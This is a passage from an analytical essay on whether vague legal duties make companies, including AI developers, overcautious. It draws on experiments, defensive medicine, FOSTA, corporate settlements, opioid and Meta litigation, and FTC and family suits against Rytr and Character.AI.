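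Heron could also spend money on looking careful. If the expected harm is $10 million and Heron has an even chance of winning in court, records that raise that chance to 65 per cent cut its expected liability by $1.5 million without preventing any harm. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), which proposes a system of insurance for AI, counts such records as a benefit of safety certification. It argues that a certificate will almost never settle a negligence case on its own, but that the documents produced during certification help insurers defend the company in court. Some of those documents may also protect the public, because a team that has to write down its test results may notice a dangerous one. A rise in spending labelled "safety" is therefore weak evidence of either overcompliance or safety unless we know what the money was spent on.

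### Experiments on unclear rules

Hoeppner and Lyhs (2016), in *Behavior Under Vague Standards*, tested the prediction of Calfee and Craswell's model in a laboratory. Participants chose how much of an activity to undertake while the researchers varied how unpredictable the permitted limit was. As the model predicts, participants held back more than was best only when the limit was slightly unpredictable, and went too far when it was more unpredictable.

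Other experiments find less compliance when rules are unclear. Feldman and Teichman (2009), in *Are All Legal Probabilities Created Equal?*, gave several hundred Israeli and American students versions of the same imaginary situation. The expected penalty was always the same, but students were less willing to comply when they were unsure what the law meant than when the law was clear but imperfectly enforced. A purely calculating company would treat the two risks alike, so the result suggests that people also use unclear wording as an excuse.

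Molleman, Nosenzo and Venema (2023), in *Ambiguity induces opportunistic rule breaking and erodes social norms*, studied whether people use ambiguity as an excuse to break a rule. American participants moved a circle across a screen to a red traffic light, where the rule was to wait for green. They started with 20 points, worth £1, and lost a point every second until they crossed the finishing line. The light turned green after 12 seconds. In one version it first turned yellow after nine seconds, which let people tell themselves that moving was not quite a breach. Compliance fell from 58 per cent to 39 per cent, although moving on yellow instead of waiting for green saved a participant only about 15 pence. The share who moved on red hardly changed, so the extra violations came from people who had waited until they had an excuse.

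Seeing another participant move after nine seconds reduced compliance by about as much, even with no yellow light. Developers also watch their rivals, and might relax their own testing if a competitor released a poorly tested model without consequences. But participants faced no penalty, so the experiment measures voluntary compliance rather than fear of being sued.

Students and online workers are also poor substitutes for a company with a legal department, but *Probabilistic Compliance*, a theoretical article about legal practice, supports the same conclusion. It argues that companies tend to take more compliant positions as uncertainty falls, and that the market for legal advice tends to erode compliance over time. Besides advising nervous clients to be careful, lawyers tell confident clients how far they can go.

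### Defensive medicine

Doctors have worked under a general duty of reasonable care for much longer than AI developers, and researchers have studied how doctors respond to it. *Perceptions of Medical Malpractice Liability and Informed Consent Among Hospital Healthcare Workers* divides defensive medicine into two kinds. "Assurance" means unnecessary tests, referrals and very detailed notes "for the file". "Avoidance" means turning away risky patients or refusing to perform risky procedures. Critics expect similar extra care, paperwork and withdrawal from AI developers.

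Doctors say they practise a great deal of defensive medicine. In a Chicago survey described in *Defensive medicine in dermatological practice*, 92 per cent of final-year medical students and 96 per cent of third-year residents reported extra measures of little clinical value. Fewer reported avoidance (34 and 43 per cent). But such surveys do not measure how much treatment would change if the legal threat disappeared.

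Michael Frakes and Jonathan Gruber used the US military's health system to measure how immunity from lawsuits affects medical care. Active-duty personnel who receive negligent treatment in a military hospital cannot sue. Their family members can sue over treatment in the same hospital, and both groups can sue over treatment in a civilian one. Military hospital closures forced some patients to change where they were treated, which let the researchers separate the effect of immunity from patients' choice of hospital. In *Defensive Medicine* (2019), they estimated, from evidence they called suggestive, that immunity reduced spending on inpatients by 5 per cent with no measurable harm to patients. An interview, *Defensive Medicine is Real and Raises Health Care Costs*, attributes much of the saving to fewer diagnostic tests and describes the effect on national spending as limited.

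The threat of a lawsuit can also discourage treatment. MD+DI's *What If We Couldn't Sue Our Doctors for Malpractice?* describes a second study of the military system, in which Frakes and Gruber found that doctors with immunity performed about 4 per cent more caesarean sections. A surgeon can be sued for an operation that goes wrong, so the defensive choice may be to operate less. An AI developer can likewise avoid one kind of complaint by having its chatbot refuse to discuss dieting, but the chatbot may then fail a teenager who needs help with an eating disorder.

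Changes in state law provide another test. Texas in 2003, and Georgia and South Carolina in 2005, made emergency doctors liable only for gross negligence, a much more serious failure than ordinary carelessness. Lawyers in those states called this "virtual immunity", according to MDedge's *Practice Economics*. *The Effect of Malpractice Reform on Emergency Department Care* (Waxman, Greenberg and colleagues, 2014) compared emergency visits by patients on Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for older people, in the three states and ten neighbouring ones from 1997 to 2011. The data covered about 3.9 million visits to 1,166 hospitals. It found no reduction in scans or hospital admissions in any of the three states. Charges per visit fell by 3.6 per cent in Georgia but did not fall in the other two.

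Other research is just as divided. *Defensive healthcare practice* cites a review in which about half of the studies of legal reforms found lower health spending and half found no significant effect.

This evidence makes modest overcompliance plausible. It is weaker evidence about the effect of vagueness, because the military study compared liability with no liability, and the three states replaced one general standard with a more lenient one that is no more precise. Developers also have less financial reason than doctors to be overcautious in testing, because they pay for their own tests, while a patient or insurer usually pays for an extra scan. But developers can withdraw a service more easily, since they can switch off a feature in an afternoon, while a doctor can't easily stop treating emergency patients.

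### Platforms after FOSTA

The best-known example of withdrawal in the technology industry followed the Allow States and Victims to Fight Online Sex Trafficking Act, or FOSTA, which became law in April 2018. Until then, websites had broad protection from liability for what their users posted. Brookings' *The politics of Section 230 reform* explains that FOSTA removed this protection from sites that "knowingly" assisted, supported or facilitated sex trafficking. The law also made it a crime to run a website with intent to promote or facilitate prostitution, punishable by up to 10 years in prison, or 25 in aggravated cases.

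Samuelson (2018) reported in *Craigslist Removes ‘Personals’ Section After Congress Passes Sex Trafficking Bill* that Craigslist, a classified advertising site, took down its American listings for dating and friendship two days after Congress passed a sex trafficking bill. The president had not yet signed it. Brookings says that many other companies closed or restricted services, including some that had little or nothing to do with trafficking.

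Prosecutors then almost never charged the new crime. GAO's *Sex Trafficking* (2021), a report by Congress's audit office, found that the Justice Department had brought only one case under it by March 2021. One person had sued for damages under the same section, and a court had dismissed the suit. Justice Department officials explained that the law was still fairly new and older criminal laws had worked well. Companies therefore gave up lawful services without any settlement and with almost no enforcement. This supports the idea that fear alone can change behaviour, and means that counting lawsuits is a poor way to measure a law's effects.

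Vagueness was only part of the reason. The threat of prison would make most managers cautious even about a fairly clear law, and FOSTA also removed a protection that had made the question of fault unimportant for many sites. When Craigslist's personals section disappeared, some people lost a way to find friends or partners, but the site also lost business that Congress had meant to stop. Zeng, Smith and Danaher describe the section as dominated by advertisements for paid sex.

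The wider effects are harder to attribute to FOSTA, because federal authorities seized Backpage, the largest site for commercial sex advertisements, five days before the law took effect. The seizure alone would have caused some of these effects. GAO found that the market then broke up among many sites and that some operators moved abroad, where American investigators had more difficulty obtaining evidence. Brookings cites studies suggesting that sex workers who lost their usual sites faced greater danger on the street.

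Liability can discourage care directly, as an earlier legal problem for websites shows. In 1991 a federal court compared the online service CompuServe, which did not review users' posts, to a bookshop and held that it was not liable for them. A New York court later held a rival, Prodigy, responsible for its users' posts because it moderated them. According to Brookings, that left companies to choose between moderating imperfectly and not moderating at all, and Congress passed the 1996 protection partly to remove that choice. In the model's terms, more care had increased the chance of losing. A developer might face the same problem if plaintiffs could use its own safety tests to prove that it knew about a danger, while a rival that had tested nothing could claim that it had not known.

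### What AI developers have held back

AI developers have restricted products for legal reasons, but the clearest cases do not fit the critics' argument very well. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there for about four weeks while it added privacy notices and an age check. In June 2024 Apple said it would delay its Apple Intelligence features in the European Union because of competition rules that require it to open its systems to other companies. The features arrived the following spring. In July 2024 Meta said it would withhold from the EU a new Llama model that could handle images, and blamed an "unpredictable" regulatory environment.

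OpenAI was responding to a direct order, so it had little uncertainty about what was required. Meta's case is closest to the critics' account, since the company complained about unpredictability and gave up a whole market for that product. But Apple and Meta were both campaigning against the European rules they blamed. The reasons given for the delays are the companies' own, and a company may find it convenient to blame a regulator for a product that wasn't ready. All three cases concerned privacy or competition law. In the United States, Character.AI's restrictions on minors followed lawsuits over alleged injuries to children, so they could be the kind of extra care that liability is supposed to produce.

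These cases do not show a developer abandoning a safe and useful product because it could not tell what an American duty of reasonable care required. Such decisions could still be common, since companies rarely announce products they never built. *To Build or Not to Build?* (2026) examines why organisations abandon AI systems or never develop them. The reasons it lists include uncertainty about how to interpret new regulations, possible product liability, and "regulatory flight", in which companies avoid places with stricter rules. The list does not show how often any of these reasons was decisive.

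Much of the rest is prediction. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) warns that companies like OpenAI and Google might decline to build AI agents for particular fields, such as medicine or law, if those agents were held to a higher standard than general ones. Lyons, writing for AEI, expects special liability for AI to discourage companies from using it and to favour large firms, which can afford the testing and the lawyers. These forecasts differ on who would withdraw. A rich company can pay for precautions more easily than a start-up with few assets, but it also has more to lose in court.

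Statements made in lobbying deserve still more caution, because a company that wants a law repealed gains by predicting that it will withdraw and loses nothing if it later stays. Szóka and colleagues may still be right that unclear obligations change how AI companies develop their technology. A useful test would compare what developers offered in states with and without a new duty, before and after it took effect. Colorado could have provided such a test, but its legislature repealed the duty of care before it applied to anyone.

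### Would liability end software's dynamism?

Dean Ball, who writes Hyperdimensional, makes a broader case against tort liability. He argues that American innovation has flourished where suing was difficult, and gives Covid vaccines, SpaceX launches, mobile phone masts and social media as examples. Software has had similar protection without a special law because the standard of care is unsettled, software seldom injures anyone physically, and users accept contracts that give up most of their claims. Ball credits software with most of the growth and innovation in the American economy over the past two decades and warns that tort liability "could bring that dynamism to a dramatic halt".

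Ball thinks this protection is already weakening. Snap, for example, faced liability after serious car crashes for a filter that displayed a user's speed. In the same essay, Ball quotes Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, as predicting that the legal system would be the biggest limit on the power of AI, because a person has to accept responsibility for what an AI system does.

The historical argument is weaker than its list of examples suggests. Governments also paid for vaccines and bought rocket launches, so legal protection does not fully explain their success. Negligence law did not stop railways or cars from spreading. Ball also mainly worries about developers being liable at all, and a clear duty would still leave them liable.

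Ball would prefer developers and their business customers to divide the risks by contract instead. That works best when the people who might be hurt are the ones who sign. A reader commented on the essay that the main dispute over AI liability concerns people who never agreed to anything. If a company's AI sales agent spread a false story that ruined a competitor, the competitor would have had no contract with the developer and no chance to bargain over the agent's safety. Customers will pay for an AI system that protects them, but they have much less reason to pay for one that protects strangers. Ball recognises this problem and suggests that contracts could include compensation for outsiders, though lawmakers would probably have to require it.

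In the Heron example, if Heron had no liability and cared only about its own costs, it would spend nothing on care and cause $100 million of harm. The vague standard made it spend $12 million, which wasted $0.7 million compared with the ideal. Liability under a vague standard is therefore much better than no liability in this example, as long as Heron keeps offering the service. The comparison is closer if the service has large benefits and the extra cost makes Heron withdraw it, which is the outcome Ball fears.

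Ball argues that liability alone gives companies only a weak incentive to prevent catastrophes, because the possible losses are so large that managers ignore them. A company also has little financial reason to distinguish between a disaster that would bankrupt it and one a hundred times worse. If this is right, unclear duties are more likely to make developers overcautious about everyday complaints than about catastrophes.

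## Settlements in corporate crime, opioids and social media

Companies in older industries have often had to choose between settling with the government and going to trial. In a few disputes, one company settled while another refused. These come closest to testing two steps in the critics' argument: that companies with good defences settle because refusing costs too much, and that courts then seldom say what the law means.

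### Arthur Andersen

In autumn 2001 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen learned that the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) was looking into its client Enron, an energy company that had hidden large debts. An Andersen lawyer reminded staff of the firm's policy on discarding papers. Employees then shredded Enron documents for about two weeks and stopped after the SEC sent a subpoena. In March 2002 federal prosecutors charged the firm with one crime, "corruptly" persuading others to withhold or destroy documents needed in an official proceeding.

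The word "corruptly" was unclear, and appeals courts disagreed about what it meant. Companies discard papers every day, and a manager who tells staff to follow the company's policy on discarding them has usually done nothing wrong. At Andersen's trial, the judge told jurors that they could convict even if the firm honestly believed its conduct was lawful. After seven days, the jurors reported that they could not agree. The judge asked them to keep trying, and three days later they found Andersen guilty.

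The fine was only $500,000, but the SEC does not let convicted firms audit public companies, so Andersen gave up that work by the end of August 2002. It had employed about 85,000 people worldwide, and within a few years only a few hundred remained. In *Arthur Andersen LLP v. United States* (2005), the Supreme Court unanimously reversed the conviction because the instructions had not required jurors to find that Andersen knew it was doing wrong. Prosecutors did not try the firm again.

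Andersen's case supports the claim that refusing to settle can harm a firm far more than the penalty would. Settlement talks failed, and the firm won its legal point three years too late to save the business. The ruling clarified the statute for everyone else, which a settlement would not have done. However, it did not establish that Andersen was innocent, since a properly instructed jury might still have convicted the firm. Andersen might also have collapsed without any criminal charge, because large clients had begun to leave before the indictment and investors who had lost money on Enron were suing.

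Few companies are as fragile as an auditor, which depends on its reputation and needs official permission to work. In *Arthur Andersen and the Myth of the Corporate Death Penalty*, Markoff (2013) looked for publicly traded companies that had failed because of a federal conviction between 2001 and 2010, and found none. This suggests that lawyers who cite Andersen as a typical result are exaggerating. However, prosecutors may have spared the companies most likely to fail, so the finding does not show that every company would survive a conviction.

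### The growth of deferred prosecution

Before Andersen's collapse, federal prosecutors had made few deferred prosecution agreements with companies. Afterwards these became a standard way to end a large case, as did non-prosecution agreements, in which prosecutors file no charges in court. The legal scholar Brandon Garrett collected these agreements, including some the government had not published, and counted 255 from 2001 to 2012 in *Too Big to Jail* (2014). About a quarter required the company to hire an outside monitor. Nearly half imposed no criminal fine, although many of the companies in those cases paid regulators or victims instead.

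The yearly number peaked at about 100 in 2015, mainly because the Justice Department offered non-prosecution agreements to Swiss banks that had helped Americans evade tax. Eighty banks signed between March 2015 and January 2016. For several years after that, the total was usually about 20 to 40.

One case produced good evidence of coercion. Prosecutors were investigating the accounting firm KPMG for selling abusive tax shelters, and its partners had just seen Andersen collapse. In 2005, KPMG agreed to pay $456 million and admit wrongdoing. It had also limited, and then stopped, its customary payments for the lawyers of employees who faced charges. In *United States v. Stein* (2008), the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that KPMG had done this because of government pressure, and that the government had violated the employees' right to counsel. The court upheld the dismissal of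 charges against 13 people, but KPMG's own agreement stayed in place. The ruling came about only because the employees, who were not parties to that agreement, went to court.

Garrett mainly complains that prosecutors ask for too little. *The Corporate Criminal as Scapegoat* (2015) examined 306 agreements made from 2001 to 2014 and found that prosecutors had charged individual employees in only about a third of the cases. Most of those charged were middle managers, and those convicted usually received light sentences. Executives can therefore use shareholders' money to end an investigation that might have reached them. This gives a company a reason to settle that is unrelated to vague law or the strength of its defence.

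Judges can do little about a deal they think is too lenient. Fokker Services, a Dutch aerospace company, told American authorities that it had sold aircraft parts to customers in Iran, Sudan and Myanmar in breach of sanctions. It agreed to pay $21 million, about what it had earned from the sales, and to obey the law for 18 months. Judge Richard Leon refused to approve the deal in 2015, partly because prosecutors had charged no individuals. In *United States v. Fokker Services* (2016), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, overruled him. Under federal law, prosecutors need a court's approval to suspend the deadline for a trial. The appeals court held that judges may use this power to check that a deal is really meant to let the company show good conduct, but not to second-guess whom prosecutors charged or with what.

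*Fokker* concerned a judge who wanted harsher terms, but its reasoning applies similarly to a judge who suspects that a company is paying too much. Neither the company nor the government would raise that concern, because both want approval. In *Fokker* both sides appealed, and the court had to appoint a lawyer to defend Leon's decision.

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. In 2021 Boeing accepted a deferred prosecution agreement over misleading statements to regulators. The Justice Department decided in 2024 that Boeing had broken the agreement. Boeing then offered to plead guilty, but Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the terms. In May 2025 the department replaced the plea with a non-prosecution agreement worth about $1.1 billion, much of it for victims' families and safety improvements. O'Connor dismissed the case in November 2025, writing that he did not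 agree that dismissal served the public interest but had no authority to refuse it.

The department also changed its general policy in May 2025. Companies that report their own crimes, cooperate and repair the damage can now expect to avoid prosecution if there are no aggravating circumstances, and most agreements should last no more than three years. The change strengthens the criticism that prosecutors are too lenient and weakens the claim that they extort money from companies, at least for companies that report themselves.

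Both complaints can be true. Prosecutors can pressure a company that might win in court into paying, and can settle cheaply with one that would almost certainly lose, because both companies want to avoid a trial. An outsider may not be able to tell from the agreements which company had the stronger case.

### When a company refuses

The FedEx and UPS cases are close to a controlled comparison between settling and refusing to settle. Both companies had delivered packages for online pharmacies that sold prescription drugs illegally, and prosecutors believed both had known. UPS signed a non-prosecution agreement in 2013 and forfeited $40 million. FedEx refused to settle, saying that it could not inspect millions of sealed parcels and that the government had never given it the list of illegal pharmacies it had requested. Prosecutors charged FedEx in 2014 and sought a fine that could have reached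 $1.6 billion.

Prosecutors dropped every charge in June 2016, a few days into the trial, and the judge described FedEx as factually innocent. FedEx had kept delivering parcels for two years under indictment. If UPS had faced the same exposure, paying $40 million would have been sensible even if its chance of losing was only 2.5 per cent. The evidence against UPS may have been stronger, since the two companies had different customers and internal emails.

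Refusing to settle does not always clarify the law. FedEx won because prosecutors dropped the case, so the judge never had to decide how much a delivery company must know about what it carries.

Cases against individuals sometimes lead courts to define an unclear term. Since 1977 the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act has made it a crime to bribe officials of a foreign government or of its "instrumentality". Whether that word covers a state-owned telephone company matters a great deal to businesses abroad. By 2014 companies had paid the United States billions of dollars in bribery cases, but no federal appeals court had defined the word. The Eleventh Circuit did so that year in *United States v. Esquenazi*, when two men appealed their convictions for bribing managers at Haiti's telephone company. One of the men was serving 15 years in prison. The court held that an instrumentality is a body that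 a government controls and that performs a function the government treats as its own. The men lost, but their appeal produced a definition after 37 years in which companies had usually preferred to pay. The history of this statute, whose main prohibition is fairly clear, strongly supports the fourth step.

### Oklahoma's opioid case

Public nuisance is vaguer than any of these criminal laws. Oklahoma's 1910 statute covers unlawful conduct or a neglected duty that "annoys, injures or endangers the comfort, repose, health, or safety of others". Courts had mainly applied it to conduct such as polluting a neighbour's land or running a disorderly house. In 2017 the state sued several manufacturers of opioid painkillers, arguing that they had created a public nuisance by playing down the risk of addiction. It also brought claims under other laws.

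Purdue Pharma, which made OxyContin, settled for $270 million in March 2019. The state then dropped everything except the nuisance claim. Teva, a maker of generic drugs, paid $85 million two days before the trial. Johnson & Johnson refused to settle, and the state asked the court to order the company to pay more than $17 billion over 30 years for treatment and prevention.

After a seven-week trial without a jury, Judge Thad Balkman ordered Johnson & Johnson to pay $572 million. He later reduced this to $465 million because he had misread the yearly cost of one programme by a factor of a thousand. In *State ex rel. Hunter v. Johnson & Johnson* (2021), the Oklahoma Supreme Court reversed the award five to one, holding that public nuisance does not cover the making, marketing and sale of lawful products. The majority pointed out that a manufacturer cannot control its product after selling it,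 and worried that the state's theory would expose companies to unlimited liability for almost any product that people misuse.

So Johnson & Johnson owed nothing, while Teva had paid $85 million and Purdue $270 million to settle a case whose main claim turned out to have no legal basis. This is close to what the critics predict, but the companies were in different positions. Purdue had pleaded guilty to misbranding OxyContin in 2007 and was considering bankruptcy, while Johnson & Johnson had sold only a small share of the state's opioids. Purdue also settled while the state's other claims were still pending, and the later nuisance ruling would not have ended those. Teva's payment is better evidence for the critics' prediction, because only the nuisance claim was left when it settled.

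Refusing to settle hurt Johnson & Johnson less than people might have thought from the headlines. The company paid for a long trial and an appeal and waited two years for the result. Its shares rose when the judge announced the first award because investors had feared a larger one. Unlike Andersen, a company that sells bandages and cancer drugs worldwide can lose a case in Oklahoma and keep its customers.

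Courts elsewhere disagreed about the same kind of claim.

| Place | Defendants that went to trial | Result |
|---|---|---|
| California | Johnson & Johnson, Teva and two others | A judge ruled for the companies in 2021 |
| New York | Teva | A jury found Teva liable in 2021, and it later settled for up to $523 million |
| Two Ohio counties | CVS, Walgreens and Walmart | A jury found them liable in 2021 and a judge ordered $650.6 million, but the state supreme court ruled in 2024 that Ohio law barred such claims |
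| San Francisco | Walgreens | A judge found it liable in 2022, and it settled for about $230 million |
| Huntington and Cabell County, West Virginia | Three drug distributors | A judge ruled for the distributors in 2022, and an appeals court revived the case in 2025 |

In 2019, neither a company deciding whether to settle nor its lawyers could have predicted this pattern. Oklahoma's supreme court could decide the question only for Oklahoma, because states can define public nuisance differently. Teva's decision to pay in Oklahoma looks poor, though the same decision would have looked wise in New York.

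Johnson & Johnson did settle with New York. It agreed in June 2021, shortly before a trial there, to pay up to $230 million. A month later it offered up to $5 billion to settle with states and local governments across the country, although its appeal in Oklahoma was still pending. Like Osprey facing eight states, the company could have a good defence in each court and still lose in one.

The fourth step holds up less well for opioids. Drug companies have agreed to pay more than $50 billion in settlements, but several courts still ruled on what public nuisance means, because many governments sued and some defendants fought the claims. The law is still uncertain in many states, partly because courts have disagreed, and more trials would not necessarily resolve the disagreement.

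### Meta's settlement with the states

The largest recent test concerns Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, which a coalition of states sued in October 2023. According to *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026), the states alleged that Meta had collected data from children under 13, lied about the safety of its platforms, and designed them in ways that drove excessive use.

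Some of these claims were vaguer than others. Federal law sets fairly definite limits on collecting data from children under 13, and a company can usually tell whether its public statements match its own research. It is much harder to tell when a feature people enjoy becomes an unfair practice. A notification about a friend's message may be useful to a teenager, and fifty a night may be harmful, but no statute specified how many Meta could send.

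The trial began in Oakland on August 18, 2026, and was expected to last until early October. Arturo Béjar, a former Meta employee, testified that Meta's internal studies found young users had harmful experiences far more often than the company admitted publicly. On Tuesday of the second week, the states questioned Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, about a feature that prompts users to take a break. They accused him of promoting it publicly even though very few teenagers used it, according to Texas Public Radio's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (2026). Meta signed the settlement the same day, denying all liability.

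The testimony probably did not produce the deal by itself, because the two sides had been negotiating for more than two years. But the timing matters for the settlement model, because by late August Meta had already paid for three years of preparation, the trial had begun, and some of the most embarrassing evidence was public. Settling could not undo any of that, but it could still avoid a verdict and several more weeks of testimony. The settlement therefore looks more like a response to the risk of losing than an attempt to save on legal fees.

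Attorneys general announced a settlement of about $17 billion, while Meta (2026) announced about $18 billion. Both figures are roughly right. They differ mainly because of Texas, which was not part of the larger group and settled separately for more than $1 billion (The Texas Tribune, 2026). PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026) added up the amounts that each of the other 51 states and territories will receive, as listed in the exhibits to the main agreement.

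| Payment | Guaranteed | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Ten instalments to 51 jurisdictions | $11.66 billion | $16.68 billion |
| Older privacy claims over Cambridge Analytica | $0.46 billion | $0.46 billion |
| Both together | $12.12 billion | $17.14 billion |
| States' investigation and legal costs | $0.075 billion | $0.075 billion |

The third row matches the "up to $17.1 billion" reported in *Attorney General Ellison secures sweeping measures from Meta to protect children* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026). Adding Texas brings the maximum to about $18 billion. Only about 70 per cent of this money is certain. Meta owed the first guaranteed instalment by September 26, 2026, and owes the others every January 15 from 2027.

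The rest, about $5 billion, depends on Meta's competitors. Snap, TikTok and YouTube would all have to accept similar limits on teenagers' use, whether by agreement, by law or voluntarily. Those with annual profits above $10 billion would also have to owe the states at least as much as Meta's conditional payments. If these conditions are not met within ten years, Meta keeps the money. The states thus have a financial incentive to get comparable terms from companies that had no part in the negotiations. Lemos and Minzner's concern about officials who are drawn to large recoveries applies directly to this clause.

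Meta must limit users under 18 to two hours a day across Facebook and Instagram and block them between midnight and 6 a.m., unless a parent agrees otherwise. Neither messaging nor videos of 22 minutes or more count towards the two hours. Meta must also hide like counts, silence most notifications at night and during school, ban filters that imitate cosmetic surgery, and offer a feed that its algorithms do not personalise. If Meta's rivals accept similar terms, the limit falls to one hour per app and the nightly block runs from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m.

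Some of these terms are far more precise than the laws behind the suit. Within a year, commercial age checks that Meta uses must mistake no more than 3 per cent of users aged 13 to 15 for adults, and no more than 10 per cent of those aged 16 and 17. Meta must also answer 90 per cent of teenagers' reports of harmful content within six hours. Meta's settlement replaced a standard with a long list of rules. It largely avoids the vagueness that defeated the FTC's order against LabMD, since an engineer can measure whether the company has met these targets.

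An independent auditor will review Meta's compliance with the settlement every year for five years, with access to its data, systems and staff. The auditor reports to a bipartisan committee of attorneys general and publishes summaries, according to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026). Most of the obligations last ten years, and the courts that approved the agreement can enforce or change them. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers approved the agreement within hours of receiving it. She found it "fair, reasonable, and equitable", according to The Kerr County Lead's *Federal judge approves Meta settlement sending over $1 billion to Texas*. She cannot have weighed every term of such a detailed agreement in that time, although she had supervised the litigation for years and had ruled against Meta on a pre-trial request in June.

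Nora Freeman Engstrom, a law professor at Stanford, told NPR that the states would have struggled to get some of the product changes through legislation. Federal judges have blocked several state laws that restrict minors' use of social media because the laws may violate the right to free speech. A company that consents to similar limits gives up that objection. Critics of regulation by settlement can reasonably complain that attorneys general obtained rules no legislature had passed, and that Meta is now urging its rivals to adopt those rules as a "new industry standard".

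Others thought the settlement was too small. Florida did not join it, and the state's attorney general called it a "weak payoff attempt" (Eastman, 2026, *Meta Agrees to $17.1 Billion Multistate Settlement*). The guaranteed payments come to about $1.2 billion a year, and Meta had earned about $16 billion in the previous quarter. Engstrom called the sum "hardly a body blow". Meta's profit fell to $9.86 billion the next quarter after a $9.9 billion charge for the settlement, but that charge covers ten years of payments (Hindustan Times, 2026, *Meta's Q3 profits dip nearly 50% after $18 billion legal settlement*).

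### What juries did in New Mexico

New Mexico also stayed out of the settlement and took Meta to trial twice in 2026. In March a jury found that Meta had misled people about how safe its platforms were for young users, and ordered it to pay $375 million. A judge later added $567 million for a teen mental health fund and required Meta to change its products in the state. The total of $942 million is about three times the most that Minnesota can receive from the settlement, although Minnesota has more than twice as many people. Meta knew about the March verdict when it settled with the other states.

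The second trial concerned Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm that obtained data from as many as 87 million Facebook users without their consent. In September jurors found that 26 of 29 statements by Meta and its leaders about privacy and content moderation were misleading. They counted more than 43 million violations, based on how many Facebook users or New Mexico residents were the audience for each statement. The law allows a penalty of up to $5,000 per violation. Judge Francis Mathew calculated that a penalty of more than $219 billion was warranted but reduced it to $25 billion, or about $570 per violation, according to The Straits Times' *Meta ordered to pay US$25b to New Mexico*.

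In the August settlement, 48 jurisdictions had accepted a combined $459 million for similar claims. New Mexico, a state of about two million people, was awarded more than 50 times that sum. If the award stands, the other jurisdictions settled for very little by comparison.

The New Mexico penalty against Meta may not stand. Meta is appealing and does not have to pay in the meantime. It had asked for a cap of about $3.4 billion, according to International Business Times Australia's *Meta Hit With Record $25 Billion Penalty in New Mexico*. The article also reports that one of Meta's lawyers told the judge that jurors had not found that any New Mexico resident saw the statements or suffered harm from them. Oklahoma lost its $465 million award against Johnson & Johnson on appeal.

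The case still supports the critics' concern about the size of potential liability. Under New Mexico's way of counting, a small state could ask for more than $200 billion over 26 statements, and the final figure depended almost entirely on what one judge considered proportionate. The case is much weaker evidence about vagueness. The jurors had to decide whether statements were misleading, which is more definite than whether a company took reasonable care, and they rejected three of the state's 29 examples. A developer can avoid this kind of liability by describing its product accurately, but it cannot easily predict how much an inaccurate description will cost.

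### What a settlement figure reveals

An outsider can't tell from Teva's $85 million settlement whether the company thought the state had a serious case or almost none. If Teva expected an award like the $465 million against Johnson & Johnson, settling for that amount made sense at an 18 per cent chance of losing. If it feared the $17 billion that the state wanted, a chance of half of one per cent was enough. Allowing for the cost of a trial would lower both percentages.

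Comparing companies that settled with companies that refused helps only a little, because each company chose which to do. FedEx and Johnson & Johnson could afford a long fight and had defences they believed in, so their victories are poor evidence that UPS and Purdue would have won. Governments also choose whether to settle. New Mexico may have gone to trial because it had unusually good evidence or because its law allowed unusually large penalties, so its awards do not measure what other states gave up by settling.

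Meta's settlement also resolved several kinds of claim for a single sum: claims that it misled the public, claims about children's data and claims about the design of its apps. An outsider cannot tell how much Meta paid for each, and only the design claims depend heavily on a vague duty. The agreement includes no admission of wrongdoing, and its terms do not set a standard of care outside the states that joined. Thousands of families and school districts are still suing over the same products and will have to prove for themselves that Meta broke the law.

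## Enforcement against AI developers so far

Most government suits against AI developers are too recent to have produced a judgment. The main targets so far are Rytr, Character.AI and OpenAI. Rytr, a small company, settled with the FTC. Character.AI settled with families and later went bankrupt. Ten states are suing OpenAI.

### Rytr's settlement and its reversal

Rytr sold a writing assistant that produced dozens of kinds of text, including emails, advertisements and customer reviews. A user could type a few words and get a detailed review of a product they had never tried. In September 2024 the FTC alleged that some subscribers had generated tens of thousands of reviews, but it did not identify any false review that someone had posted. It accused Rytr of giving others the means to deceive people and argued that offering the review tool was itself unfair.

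Rytr settled with the FTC without admitting a violation. It paid nothing but agreed not to sell any service dedicated to writing reviews. The commissioners had voted 3–2 for the case. In December 2025, after the commission's membership had changed and Andrew Ferguson, one of the dissenters, had become chairman, the FTC set the settlement order aside. It concluded that the complaint had not shown a violation and that the order burdened AI innovation.

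Rytr's case closely fits the critics' argument. The commissioners disagreed about whether "unfair" covered a tool with lawful uses. The FTC pursued a small company, although any general chatbot can write a fake review. A trial would probably have cost Rytr more than the feature was worth, so no court examined the FTC's theory. Rytr gave up a feature that the agency later considered lawful.

Rytr faced no penalty for a first violation, however, so the pressure to settle came from the cost of a defence and not from the risk of a penalty. The reversal came from a new majority that disagreed with the old one, and a later majority could return to the first view, so a company still cannot tell from the two decisions whether it may sell a tool that writes reviews.

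### Character.AI's limits, settlements and bankruptcy

Megan Garcia was the first of several parents to sue Character.AI, over her son's death, and a federal judge allowed her suit to proceed in May 2025. Families in Texas, Colorado and New York also sued. The Texas attorney general opened an investigation, and the FTC ordered Character.AI and six other companies to explain how they protected children who used their chatbots. Kentucky sued Character.AI in January 2026 under its consumer protection and privacy laws. Pennsylvania later sued over chatbots that posed as licensed psychiatrists. Its suit relied on a much more definite duty, since a company can find out whether a psychiatrist has a licence.

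Character.AI stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots in November 2025, though no court had ordered it to. In January 2026 the company and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and other families on undisclosed terms. Garcia's case ended before a jury could decide how much care the developer of a companion chatbot owes a teenager. It left only the early ruling, in which the judge also declined to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech at that stage.

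The limit on minors is hard to call overcompliance because the company was responding to specific deaths and injuries, although some teenagers lost a harmless pastime. Most of the pressure also came from parents, and an attorney general's freedom to choose defendants had little to do with it.

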